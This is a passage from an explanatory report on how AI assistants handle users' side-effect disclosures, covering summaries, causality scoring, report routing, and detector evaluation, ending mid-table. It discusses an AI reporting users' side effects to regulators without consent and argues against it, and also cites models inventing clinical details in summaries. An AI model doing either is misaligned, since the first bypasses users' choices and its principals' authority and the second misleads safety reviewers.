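> The user wrote, "my lips have been a bit swollen since I started lisinopril on Monday." They gave their age as 52 but didn't give their sex, the brand, the dose, their reason for taking lisinopril, any other medicines they take, or how the swelling is now.

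A language model might produce this instead:

> A 52-year-old woman with high blood pressure developed lisinopril-induced angioedema within hours of her first 10 mg tablet. There was no airway involvement.

It reads more like a medical record, and the model has made up most of it. The user did not mention being a woman, having high blood pressure (lisinopril also treats heart failure) or taking 10 mg. The user also did not say that the swelling began within hours, that it was angioedema, or that lisinopril caused it. The last sentence is the worst addition, because the user never said anything about breathing or swallowing, and a reviewer who read "no airway involvement" might treat the case as less urgent.

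Replacing the user's description with a diagnosis can also distort the statistics. Companies code each event using MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary that has separate terms for lip swelling and angioedema. If an assistant routinely reported lip swelling as angioedema, a medicine could falsely appear to cause angioedema. Trained staff should choose the code, working from the user's own words.

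Software can easily catch some of these errors by comparing the summary with the conversation and rejecting any medicine, dose or diagnosis that the user did not mention. The assistant can also show the user the summary before saving it, but the summary should be in plain words, because few people would know whether to correct a term like "angioedema".

### Whether the medicine was to blame

The assistant doesn't need to decide whether lisinopril caused the swelling, because a volunteered report counts as a suspected reaction with or without an opinion on the cause. A wrong opinion could also do harm. If the assistant replied "that's probably not the tablets", the user might take another tablet, and the company might drop the report, as Novo Nordisk did in the stroke case. The assistant can still warn that swollen lips can be a reaction to lisinopril, because that is true whatever caused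 the swelling this time.

Assessors judge the cause later, often using the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions from 1981. An unknown answer scores zero. The lisinopril message would score as follows:

| Question | Yes | No | The message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 (it is on the label) |
| Did the event begin after the medicine? | +2 | −1 | +2 ("since I started") |
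| Did it improve after stopping, or after an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did a test find a toxic level of the medicine? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar medicine before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

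The total is 3, which makes this reaction "possible". A score of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite". A fourth point is arguable, because Lopez and colleagues treated visible signs such as swelling as objective evidence, but the rating would still be "possible". If the swelling went down after the user stopped the tablets and a doctor ruled out other causes, the score would rise by three, to "probable", but both facts would emerge after the conversation. Restarting lisinopril could add two more points, but it would be dangerous.

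The World Health Organization and its Uppsala centre use categories instead of points: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, and two for reports with too little information. The lisinopril message would most likely be rated "possible" here too, since the timing fits but nobody knows what happened when the user stopped the tablets.

Language models have had mixed results with this task. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had GPT-5.2 score reports from the FDA's database on the Naranjo scale and compared its scores with those of three pharmacy students and a doctor at Novo Nordisk. The model chose the same final category as the human assessors in 45% of cases. On a sample of 100 reports, agreement rose to 72% after the researchers adjusted a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary.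 They adjusted it to match the human answers, so the model might do worse on reports that nobody had assessed.

The human assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of the 723 reports because the treatment dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often inferred the timing from context and gave the full two points. It also rated 31 cases as "probable", while the assessors rated none that highly. A model that assumes missing facts when it scores a report may well do the same when it writes a summary, so a stated time, such as the lisinopril user's "on Monday", is valuable.

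Lopez and colleagues had several AI agents share the work of judging whether a medicine caused an event, and reached 79.4% agreement with experts across 1,562 medicine-event pairs. Rating every pair "doubtful" would have achieved 56%. The system was not fully automatic, because a junior assessor turned the agents' explanations into scores. It did worst at judging whether something else could explain the event. The experts rated only ten pairs "probable" and none "definite", which suggests that most reports can support only weak conclusions about cause.

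Expert judgment is also a fairly weak standard. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior specialists assessed the same 31 pairs. Their agreement was 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.2, but they will still lack facts the user never gave.

### Jokes and inventions

Some of the side effects people describe to an assistant never happened. Users test chatbots, make jokes and invent examples, and a few may want to damage a company. Asking for an age does little to screen out false reports, because anyone can make up a number.

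The assistant should be slow to dismiss a message because of its tone. "Lisinopril has turned my lips into a bouncy castle lol" may well describe real swelling. If the assistant can't tell whether the side effect is real, it should give any urgent warning first and then ask, "Has this happened to you, or is it an example?" The same question works when the message might be about homework or fiction, and it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, a manufacturer's assistant should pass the message to a human reviewer and note the doubt.

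Deliberate fabrication is harder to deal with, because software can send many messages with little effort. Suppose a new medicine has 1,000 genuine reports, and 4 of them (0.4%) mention hearing loss. Other medicines have the same share, so the proportional reporting ratio is 1. If someone then submits 40 invented cases of hearing loss, the share rises to 44 in 1,040, or about 4.2%, and the ratio rises to more than 10.

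Reviewers might notice that the cases arrived together or used similar wording, and could be more confident in them if they could contact the people who sent them. For a serious and unexpected event, it is therefore worth asking the user for an email address or phone number, even though a report is valid without one.

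## Passing the report on

If the lisinopril user wrote to a manufacturer's assistant, the company's safety staff must see the remark and decide whether to report it. If the user wrote to a general-purpose assistant, nobody has that duty, so the assistant's developer must decide how much help with reporting to offer and whether the assistant should ever report a side effect without the user's agreement.

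### From the chat to the safety team

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade body, gives practical advice on the first of these situations. ABPI's *Guidance notes on the management of safety information and product complaints* (2021) covers company websites, apps and chatbots. The notes are informal and older than today's assistants, but they combine well with E2D(R1), the international guideline, to give a workable procedure:

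1. Tell users at the start. A notice should explain that the company collects any side effects they mention, that the law requires this, and that staff may get in touch. For example: "If you mention a side effect, our safety team will receive what you wrote and may have to send it to the medicines regulator."
2. Time-stamp the message. ABPI advises recording both the date when the user posted it and the date when anyone working for the company first became aware of it. The time zone matters too. A message sent from Los Angeles at 11 p.m. on June 1 reaches Frankfurt on June 2, and a company that counted from the later date could miss its deadline by a day.
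3. Send the user's exact words to trained staff, within one business day if possible. ABPI's advice covers every side effect, even if it is minor, already on the label or already with the regulator. It suggests saving a screenshot of the relevant part only, which would keep the email to the boss out of the file. The extract still needs any earlier message that gives the medicine, the timing or the user's age.
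4. Let a person decide whether the report is valid and how serious the event is. The reviewer checks the four minimum criteria, then considers what else could have caused the event, whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, and what information is missing. Software can suggest answers and put urgent cases first.
5. Check for duplicates. The user's doctor may report the same swelling, and the user may mention it in three separate chats. Staff can link matching reports by case number or withdraw the extra ones.
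6. Follow up. Trained staff should ask specific questions and record every attempt, including those that fail. New medical information starts a fresh deadline for an updated report, but correcting the company's own mistake does not.
7. Keep an audit trail. The log should contain the original message, both dates, what the software flagged, who decided what and why, and when the report went out. Staff should also compare totals. If the assistant flagged 412 messages in a week and the safety team received 409, someone has to find the other three.

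Duplicates are hard to spot when reports contain little detail. Two records of a 52-year-old with swollen lips on lisinopril might describe one person or two. Mistakes matter most for rare events. If two patients in a database have hearing loss on a new medicine, counting one twice raises the total to three, and merging their records lowers it to one. The assistant can help by asking whether the user has told anyone else about the reaction, as long as the company keeps the report whatever the answer.

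Some users will ask the company not to pass their remark on. A manufacturer's assistant can't promise that, because the company has a legal duty to report it. The assistant can tell users that they don't have to give a name.

The procedure works only if the company can read the conversations. ABPI applies the usual duties to apps that store information where company staff could reach it. For apps that keep information only on the user's phone, it suggests encouraging patients to report side effects to a health professional, the company or the regulator. A manufacturer whose assistant runs entirely on the phone would therefore need to put that advice in the assistant's replies.

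### If the user closes the chat halfway

The system should save the remark as soon as the user sends it. If it files a report only after its last question, it will lose the remarks of users who leave before then.

If the user's messages already meet the four minimum criteria, the company has a valid case and can't wait for the user to come back. The lisinopril message on its own lacks an identifiable patient, so it isn't yet a reportable case. Under the European Medicines Agency's edition of E2D(R1), the company should still make a reasonable effort to get the missing detail. A patient support programme would usually have the user's phone number, but a public website may have no way to reach them.

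ABPI says companies should have a procedure for including incomplete cases in their search for new risks, so staff should keep the record even if they never hear from the user again. If the user returns two days later and gives an age, day zero is the date of that second message.

### Four levels of help from a general-purpose assistant

A general-purpose assistant usually has no safety team behind it. It can leave reporting to the user or help with some of the work:

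| What the assistant does | Who sends the report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about reporting | Nobody, unless the user already knows how | Many people don't know that they can report |
| Says that reporting is possible, and where | The user, starting from a blank form | The user has to write everything out again |
| Drafts the form | The user, after checking it | The user may overlook a mistake in the draft |
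| Submits the form after explicit approval | The assistant, on the user's behalf | The user may approve without reading |

It is often reasonable for the assistant not to mention reporting. The regulator would learn almost nothing new from another report of a dry cough on lisinopril, for example. The assistant has more reason to mention reporting when the event is serious, when the label doesn't list it, or when the medicine is new. In the UK and the EU, an inverted black triangle in the patient leaflet marks medicines that regulators are monitoring especially closely.

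Drafting the form seems the best default once a report is worth making. It saves the user most of the typing and leaves the decision with them. The assistant should offer only after any urgent advice, and it should wait if the user might need an ambulance. Suppose the lisinopril user comes back the next day to say that the swelling has gone and the doctor has changed the tablets. The assistant could reply:

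> I'm glad the swelling has gone. If you'd like to report the reaction to the FDA, I can draft the form for you to check and send.

If the user ignores the offer, the assistant should drop it. If the user closes the chat before the draft is finished, the assistant should send nothing.

An assistant can submit the form only if it can act on websites, and such assistants already exist. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that work across the apps a user connects. Users define what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check runs before they act.

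An agent should get the user's approval for each side effect report, not rely on a standing instruction. A user who once told an agent to "deal with my health paperwork" hasn't agreed to tell a regulator about a sexual side effect of an antidepressant. The agent should show the user the completed form and name the recipient, then send only the version the user approves. Afterwards it should give the user a copy and any reference number. If the user's doctor also reports the reaction, the doctor can quote that number to make the duplicate easier to find.

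### Where reports go and what the forms contain

The forms that patients can send to regulators cover much the same ground in the United States, the UK and the EU:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to report | MedWatch, using the consumer form (3500B), or 1-800-332-1088 | Yellow Card website or app, or 0800 731 6789 | The national system; the side effects section of the patient leaflet says how to reach it |
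| The event | What happened, when, any serious outcome such as a hospital stay, and relevant test results | What happened, when it began and ended, how bad it was, and whether the patient has recovered | Usually a description, dates and outcome |
| The medicine | Name, maker, strength, dose, dates, reason for use, lot number, and what happened on stopping or restarting | Name, dose, dates, reason for use, and the brand and batch if known | Usually name, dose, dates and reason for use; batch for some medicines |
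| The patient | Initials, age, sex, weight, health conditions, allergies and other medicines | Initials, age, sex, weight, medical history and other recent medicines | Usually age, sex and medical history |
| The reporter | Contact details, and whether the FDA may share them with the manufacturer | Contact details | Usually contact details |

The EU column is less exact because each country designs its own form. A Dutch patient, for example, reports to Lareb, the national pharmacovigilance centre.

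An assistant could use the original lisinopril message to fill in the medicine, the swollen lips and the date of that Monday, but it should leave the dose, the maker and the reason for treatment blank. The user has to decide whether the FDA may share their contact details with the manufacturer, so the assistant shouldn't tick that box in advance. If the assistant doesn't know which country the user is in, it should ask before naming a regulator.

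### Reporting without asking

A general-purpose assistant could go one level further and report side effects to the regulator without the user's permission. The argument for this is that few people report reactions themselves. Suppose 500,000 people take a new medicine and it damages the hearing of one in every 10,000. If patients and doctors report 6% of those fifty cases, the regulator receives three reports. If ten of the fifty people mention the problem to an assistant, automatic reports could bring the total to about a dozen. The regulator might then investigate months earlier, before the medicine damaged more people's hearing.

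Automatic reporting would also include people who would never fill in a form, such as those who haven't connected their symptom with the medicine.

However, the volume of reports would be a serious problem. If one in a thousand of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week mentioned a side effect, automatic reporting would produce about 12 million reports a year, twice as many as the FDA had been processing. The reports would be spread across regulators worldwide, but many would describe nausea or tiredness that the labels already list, and staff would have to find the reports of hearing loss among them.

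Many of the 12 million would be duplicates, because a person with nausea may mention it in a dozen chats in a month. An assistant with no memory between chats couldn't link those chats to the same user.

The reports would also be hard to verify, because a user who doesn't know that a report exists can't correct it. If the assistant asks follow-up questions for the report without saying so, it deceives the user about why it is asking. If it explains the reason, it could easily ask for permission as well.

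Finally, the user has a right to decide whether the report is passed on. Someone who takes medicine for HIV or depression may not want a government agency to hear about it, even if the report leaves out their name, and shouldn't have to justify that to an assistant.

### What informal reports have added

The case for automatic reporting depends on whether casual remarks contain useful information that regulators don't already receive. The closest evidence comes from social media. Much of the recent work concerns GLP-1 drugs, the group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes semaglutide. (Researchers often include tirzepatide, a related drug.)

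The University of Georgia's *The side effects no one reported* describes a University of Pennsylvania study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, that covered more than 400,000 Reddit posts by nearly 70,000 people over five years. About 44% of these people reported at least one side effect. Nausea was common, as expected, but fatigue was the second most common side effect, although trials had given it less emphasis. Nearly 4% of those with side effects, or roughly 1,200 people, described reproductive problems such as irregular periods. Others described chills or hot flushes.

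These drugs act on the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hormones and body temperature, so a link is plausible. But losing weight might also explain some of the changes. The researchers presented the symptoms as leads to investigate and did not claim that the drugs caused them.

A second team compared online accounts with the FDA's database directly. Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *AskGLP1*, started with nearly 8.5 million Reddit posts, used language models to find personal experiences of the drugs, and added reviews from the health website WebMD. They compared posts that reported a side effect with 295,786 reports to the FDA:

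| Side effect | Reddit posts | WebMD reviews | FDA reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 14.1% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Raised blood sugar | 0.04% | 0.23% | 6.0% |

Injection-site pain and pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, also made up a larger share of the FDA's reports. The overall differences remained when the researchers counted only consumers' reports to the FDA. This suggests that people describe different problems online from those they report officially, and that online posts are especially useful for finding everyday ones. The percentages are shares of what people wrote, so they can't show how common each side effect is.

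They can also mislead about how drugs compare. Xue and colleagues note that trials comparing tirzepatide and semaglutide directly found similar rates of nausea, but nausea appeared in 29.1% of tirzepatide posts that reported a side effect and 38.3% of semaglutide ones.

Most of these posts would make poor case reports. Of the 163,135 Reddit posts in the final collection, about 9% gave an age group and 7% gave a sex. At most 17% gave either, and the rest would lack an identifiable patient unless they included another identifying detail, such as initials. For 43% of the side effects the team extracted from Reddit, the writer hadn't named the drug. The researchers could often infer it because the post came from a forum about one drug, but they couldn't do that with a private chat. The team also had no account identifiers, so it counted posts by the same person separately.

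*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 studies that compared social media with another source, most often official reports. The patterns of side effects were generally similar, but individual effects appeared less often on social media. The review found social media useful for detecting new or unexpected effects and for detecting effects sooner, and the researchers in most of the studies recommended it as a supplement to existing systems. But many studies in this field look at only one drug or a few, and Golder and colleagues warn that the choice of drug and method may have influenced the results.

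The best-known negative result comes from WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017 and searched Twitter and Facebook for statistical signs of new side effects. Golder and colleagues quote the project's conclusion that the approach "performs poorly and cannot be recommended at the expense of other pharmacovigilance activities". Software has become much better at recognising side effects since then, so a new test might give a better result, although the software still couldn't supply details that people left out.

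WEB-RADR also helped to produce the Yellow Card app. British reports rose after the app appeared, and even allowing for publicity, that rise is at least as encouraging as anything the project found by searching posts. An assistant that drafts a form would also make it easier for people to report on purpose.

None of these studies tested private chats or automatic case reports. The two GLP-1 studies found patterns by analysing public posts in bulk, without sending a regulator a report about each person. An AI company could look for similar patterns across its chats and share only totals. That would still raise privacy questions, but it would avoid filling official databases with cases nobody can check.

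### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders for now, even about severe misconduct. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no established way to handle such reports. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

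A side effect report accuses nobody of wrongdoing, so it isn't exactly whistleblowing, and a mistaken one would usually do less damage. But Anthropic's doubts about the model's judgment still apply, since Claude would have to decide from a few words whether the event was real and worth reporting. If severe misconduct doesn't justify contacting outsiders without permission, a user's swollen lips after taking lisinopril are even less likely to justify it.

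OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly says that its models should not make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. They follow a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". An OpenAI model therefore shouldn't report a side effect just because it calculates that other patients would benefit.

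OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organising it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Offering to draft a report form fits that description well, unlike reporting in secret. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

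One of the new version's examples resembles the lisinopril case. A user who told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant now wants a message asking her colleagues to change restaurants. Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) explains that ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't mention the swollen lips in the email to the boss. However, these documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI admits that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

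Rules for a model don't bind the company in the same way. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compares AI companies' policies on passing information to the authorities. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with governments or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to any person. The policy doesn't require the harm to be imminent or the victim to be identifiable.

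Anthropic could argue that this wording covers a dangerous new side effect, since future patients also count as people. But it would struggle to show that sending one user's remark was "reasonably necessary", because regulators rarely act on a single report.

A model working in a manufacturer's assistant should still pass on the lisinopril remark, because the company has instructed it to forward side effects and has told users how it will handle those reports. In a general-purpose chat, the same model should keep the remark private.

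### A public-health duty

Someone who favours automatic reporting could compare side effects to infectious diseases. In many countries, doctors must report measles or tuberculosis to the authorities whether or not the patient agrees, because an unreported case could harm other people. Some countries also require health professionals to report side effects. An unreported reaction to a new medicine can harm strangers too, and a case report doesn't need the patient's name. People who take medicines already benefit from earlier patients' reports, so it seems fair that they contribute in turn.

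A careful supporter would also limit the duty. The assistant would report only serious events missing from the label of a recently launched medicine, and only to the regulator. The company would tell users about this when they signed up. Some websites already give users a similar warning. Medthority's *Adverse event reporting*, a page on a website for health professionals, reserves the company's right to report any adverse event that people mention on its platform, but doesn't promise that it will.

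This version answers much of the objection about volume, because it leaves out the nausea and the dry coughs. A clear notice would also remove the secrecy. But the comparison with measles is weaker than it looks, because a doctor or a laboratory can confirm measles, and one confirmed case may require action the same day. One unconfirmed remark about hearing loss is useful mainly alongside others like it. Legislators also decided which diseases doctors must report, to whom, and with what protection for patients. If the public-health argument is right, it is a reason to pass a similar law for AI companies, with the same kinds of limits, but it doesn't justify a model or its company taking on the duty without such a law.

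Legislators would also need to know how much a legal duty to report would gain over asking users to report. Suppose ten people tell an assistant about hearing loss and five agree to report it. The regulator receives five reports instead of ten, but those five can include ages, dates and a way to contact the patient, so they might well be more useful than the ten. If only one in ten agreed, the argument for a legal duty would be much stronger. Developers could estimate how many would agree by offering to draft the form and counting how many users accept.

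## Measuring missed reports and false alarms

A company can count its assistant's false alarms by reading the flagged messages. Counting the side effects the assistant missed is much harder. If the assistant fails to flag the lisinopril user's message, the message stays among thousands of other unflagged chats, and nobody has a reason to open it. The company therefore has to estimate the assistant's recall, the share of real disclosures that it flags.

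### Why rare disclosures cause so many false alarms

Suppose a manufacturer's assistant handles 100,000 chats a month, and 1% of them contain a disclosure. Its detector catches 95% of the disclosures and wrongly flags 2% of the other chats. A general-purpose assistant uses the same detector, but only 0.05% of its chats contain a disclosure. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

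| Per 100,000 chats | Manufacturer's assistant | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with a disclosure | 1,000 | 50 |
| Caught | 950 | 47.5 on average |
| Missed | 50 | 2.5 on average |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,980 | 1,999 |
| Precision (share of flags that are real) | 32% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It raises about the same number of false alarms in each, but the general-purpose assistant has only a twentieth as many real disclosures to set against them. If *p* is the share of chats that contain a disclosure, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other chats wrongly flagged, then precision is

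*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

To reach 32% precision, the general-purpose assistant would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of chats to about 0.1%.

Accuracy, the share of chats that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The manufacturer's detector is right about 98% of the time, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that high accuracy on rare events can hide how little a system is worth in practice.

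If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the manufacturer's 2,930 flags take about 147 hours, close to one person's full-time job. The general-purpose company's reviewers would spend more than two hours reading about 43 flags to find one disclosure. With 100 million chats a day, they would get about two million flags daily, so the company would need a second stage of software to discard most of them.

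Reviewers also become less reliable when nearly everything they read is a false alarm. People are more likely to miss rare errors than frequent ones, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The group included regulators, drug companies and academics.

False alarms also affect users. Suppose the general-purpose assistant asks everyone it flags, "Has this happened to you?" About 42 of every 43 people it asks will have had no side effect. Someone who has 50 chats a month would get a needless question about once a month. That rate may be tolerable for a short question, but not for a warning to call an ambulance.

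*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, recommends reporting how many alerts there are for a given number of specimens and how much work it takes to check them. The manufacturer here could report 29 flags per 1,000 chats, 20 of them false. A manager would learn much more from that than from "98% accurate".

### How many false alarms to accept

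A company can usually catch more disclosures by flagging more doubtful messages. Suppose a looser setting raises recall from 95% to 98% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. Suppose too that the company considers one missed disclosure as bad as 100 false alarms.

| Assistant and setting | Missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's, strict | 50 | 1,980 | 6,980 |
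| Manufacturer's, loose | 20 | 3,960 | 5,960 |
| General-purpose, strict | 2.5 | 1,999 | 2,249 |
| General-purpose, loose | 1 | 3,998 | 4,098 |

The manufacturer should choose the loose setting and the general-purpose company the strict one. The F1 score would wrongly favor the strict setting for the manufacturer, because it falls from 0.48 to 0.33 under the loose setting. CIOMS notes that F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and recommends balancing them according to the consequences of each kind of error.

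The figure of 100 is a judgement, and a single figure for all symptoms is too crude. Missing swollen lips in someone taking lisinopril is far worse than missing a dry cough, so a company could set its assistant to flag symptoms more readily when they might be urgent.

### Planting test messages

A company can estimate recall by sending the assistant messages that staff know to be disclosures and counting how many it flags. If it flags all 59 out of 59, the company can say with 95% confidence that recall on messages of that kind is above 95%. A detector with a recall of exactly 95% would flag all 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 messages, the probability would be about 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

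If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs 93 messages. It should decide this beforehand, because even a detector with 97% recall would catch all 59 only about one time in six. It also can't keep trying new batches of 59 until one passes, because a detector with exactly 95% recall would have an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The result applies only to messages like the ones in the test. Testing the detector on fifty-nine versions of the lisinopril remark would show very little about how well it catches reports of hearing loss on a new medicine. Staff also tend to write clearer disclosures than users do. Real messages are better, but if the company uses only those the detector has already flagged, the test will leave out the disclosures the detector missed. Reports that patients made by phone would be a fairer source of wording.

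Some of the test messages should go through the live system to the safety team. This would reveal a delay like the one at Novo Nordisk, where a report of suicidal thoughts waited for weeks in a review queue. Staff must mark these messages in a way that neither the detector nor the reviewer can see, and remove them before anyone sends an invented case to a regulator.

### Reading unflagged chats

The company can also have people read a random sample of the chats that the detector did not flag. In the manufacturer's example, 50 of these 97,070 chats contain a missed disclosure.

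Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen chats and find no missed disclosures. By a common rule of thumb, when *n* random checks find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is one chat in 1,000, or about 97 missed disclosures, so recall could be as low as 950 / (950 + 97), or about 91%. If 50 disclosures had actually been missed, a sample of this size would contain none of them about one time in five.

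To show that recall was at least 95%, staff would have to read about 5,800 chats and find no missed disclosures. At three minutes a chat, that would take 290 hours. For the general-purpose assistant, finding no missed disclosures in a sample of 3,000 chats would be almost useless, because there could still be 98 among the unread chats, against 47.5 caught. Recall could therefore be as low as a third.

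The company should sample unflagged chats both with and without a detected mention of a medicine, and weight each group by its size. Reading only the chats with a detected mention could save staff time, but CIOMS warns that this kind of shortcut can make recall look too high, because the disclosures that are hardest for the detector to catch may also be the least likely to enter the sample. For example, a search for correctly spelled medicines would miss "day 3 on zolof".

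People who read randomly chosen chats to look for side effects will miss some disclosures. Adding a few known disclosures to the chats shows how many they notice. Reading private chats also intrudes on users' privacy, even when the purpose is to test the system. But random reading can reveal kinds of disclosure that nobody thought to test for, so a manufacturer should do some of it even if the resulting estimate is rough.

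### Comparing two detectors

A third method runs a second, differently built detector on the same chats. Staff read everything that either detector flags and keep the real disclosures. Suppose the first detector found 950 disclosures and the second found 800, including 760 that the first had also found. The first detector caught 95% of the second's disclosures (760 / 800). If it caught the same share of all disclosures, there were 950 / 0.95 = 1,000 in total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

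The calculation assumes that the detectors miss disclosures independently, so that a disclosure missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. This is rarely true, because almost any detector can easily catch "Lisinopril made my lips swell", while most have difficulty with a vague remark about feeling puffy. Suppose the chats contained another 200 disclosures too vague for either detector. The company would still calculate a recall of 95%, because the counts would not change, but the real recall would be 950 out of 1,200, or 79%.

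Two prompts for the same language model would probably miss many of the same reports. A language model and a dictionary search should have fewer misses in common. The company could also use a source that doesn't depend on software, such as patients who phoned to report a reaction they had already mentioned to the assistant. There may be few such cases, but the share of them that the assistant caught is a useful check on the other estimates.

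### Building the test set

A random sample of chats is a poor test of recall because it contains so few disclosures. *Adverse Drug Reaction Identification and Extraction in Social Media*, a scoping review, describes a team that collected 400,000 posts and tested its system on 480 of them. A random sample of 480 chats would contain about five disclosures in the manufacturer's example and usually none in the general-purpose one.

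Test designers therefore add disclosures, which inflates the measured precision. If half the messages in a test were disclosures, the detector from the example would have a precision of 98%, compared with 32% or 2% in use. CIOMS recommends estimating precision by running the detector on a random sample of real cases and checking everything it flags. The company has to repeat the check whenever it changes the detector.

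A test set also needs the hard cases from the earlier section, such as negation, slang and second-hand accounts. Each disclosure should be paired with a similar message that differs in one important way and isn't a disclosure. For example, "My lips swelled on lisinopril" could be paired with "Can lips swell on lisinopril?" The detector should get credit only if it handles both correctly. Otherwise a system that flagged every message containing a medicine and a symptom would score well.

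A test with too many hard cases can make a system look worse than it is. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* describes a test with the same number of reports for each count of suspected drugs from 2 to 11, although reports with fewer drugs are more common in practice. This choice may have affected the scores. It makes sense to keep a difficult set of cases for finding weaknesses and a more typical set for estimating performance.

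**Languages and dialects.** Native speakers should write the messages, because translations tend to keep English phrasing. Someone in Glasgow might say that a tablet "gives me the boak", meaning it makes them feel sick. CIOMS says that if software for recognising adverse events in free text is for broad use, its test should cover the relevant languages, a range of medicines and events, and both patients and professionals.

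The test should include chats in which the user names the medicine 3, 10 or 50 messages before mentioning the symptom, with mentions of other people's medicines in between. Reporting recall for each distance would show where the system starts failing to link the symptom to the right medicine.

Serious and rare events need their own scores. Suppose a test has 980 familiar complaints, of which the detector catches 960, and 20 serious reactions missing from the label, of which it catches 8. Overall recall is about 97%, but recall on the serious reactions, which matter most to a regulator, is 40%. *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* found a similar problem with statistical methods for detecting harmful drug combinations. Testing them only on common events could change which method looked best.

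Each group needs enough messages to support a conclusion. A company that wants to show 95% recall on both serious and non-serious events in each of seven languages needs at least 826 disclosures (59 for each of 14 groups), even if the detector misses none.

Developers must not tune the system on the test data, and CIOMS says they should settle all their design decisions before they first see it. CIOMS also warns that the training and test data may cover the same few medicines, when the system will have to handle many more. Leaving some medicines out of the training data entirely, then testing on them, would show how well the system handles new ones.

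### Agreeing on the right answers

Two trained people should independently label every conversation, following written instructions, and a third should settle any disagreements. CIOMS prefers annotators blinded to the model under test, so that they don't favour its answers.

Simple agreement can look impressive when disclosures are rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 chats and each marks 10 as disclosures, but they choose the same chat only five times. They agree on 990 of the 1,000 chats, or 99%, and yet each rejected half of the other's disclosures. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

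κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

Here chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so κ is about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A company should clarify its labeling instructions before using labels like these to judge a detector.

Staff should save their separate labels before discussing them. In their review of language models and drug safety, Kim and colleagues kept their first judgements of study quality and could report 90.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.837. They had not kept their separate decisions about which studies to include, so they could not calculate a kappa for those.

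Labels can be wrong even when the people assigning them agree. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* used three experts who had tested their agreement in a pilot, but cautions that their judgement is not an absolute truth. Some messages are ambiguous, such as "Can metformin upset your stomach?" with no other context. The company should report these separately instead of labelling them "yes" or "no".

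### Results for different groups of users

A detector can have high overall recall and still do poorly for some users. If it catches 873 of 900 disclosures in English and 77 of 100 in Spanish, its overall recall is 95%, but it misses 23% of the disclosures in Spanish.

Details that have nothing to do with the medicine may also affect a model's judgement. In *Robust or Suggestible*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) took 1,000 reports about adult cancer patients from the FDA's database. They gave each patient's age, sex, weight, disease and medicine to two models and asked whether the reported adverse event would happen. They then added one of 25 descriptions, such as "a homeowner" or "a postgraduate degree holder", and told the model to answer as a family doctor, a specialist or a patient.

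| Model, answering as a family doctor | Description | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
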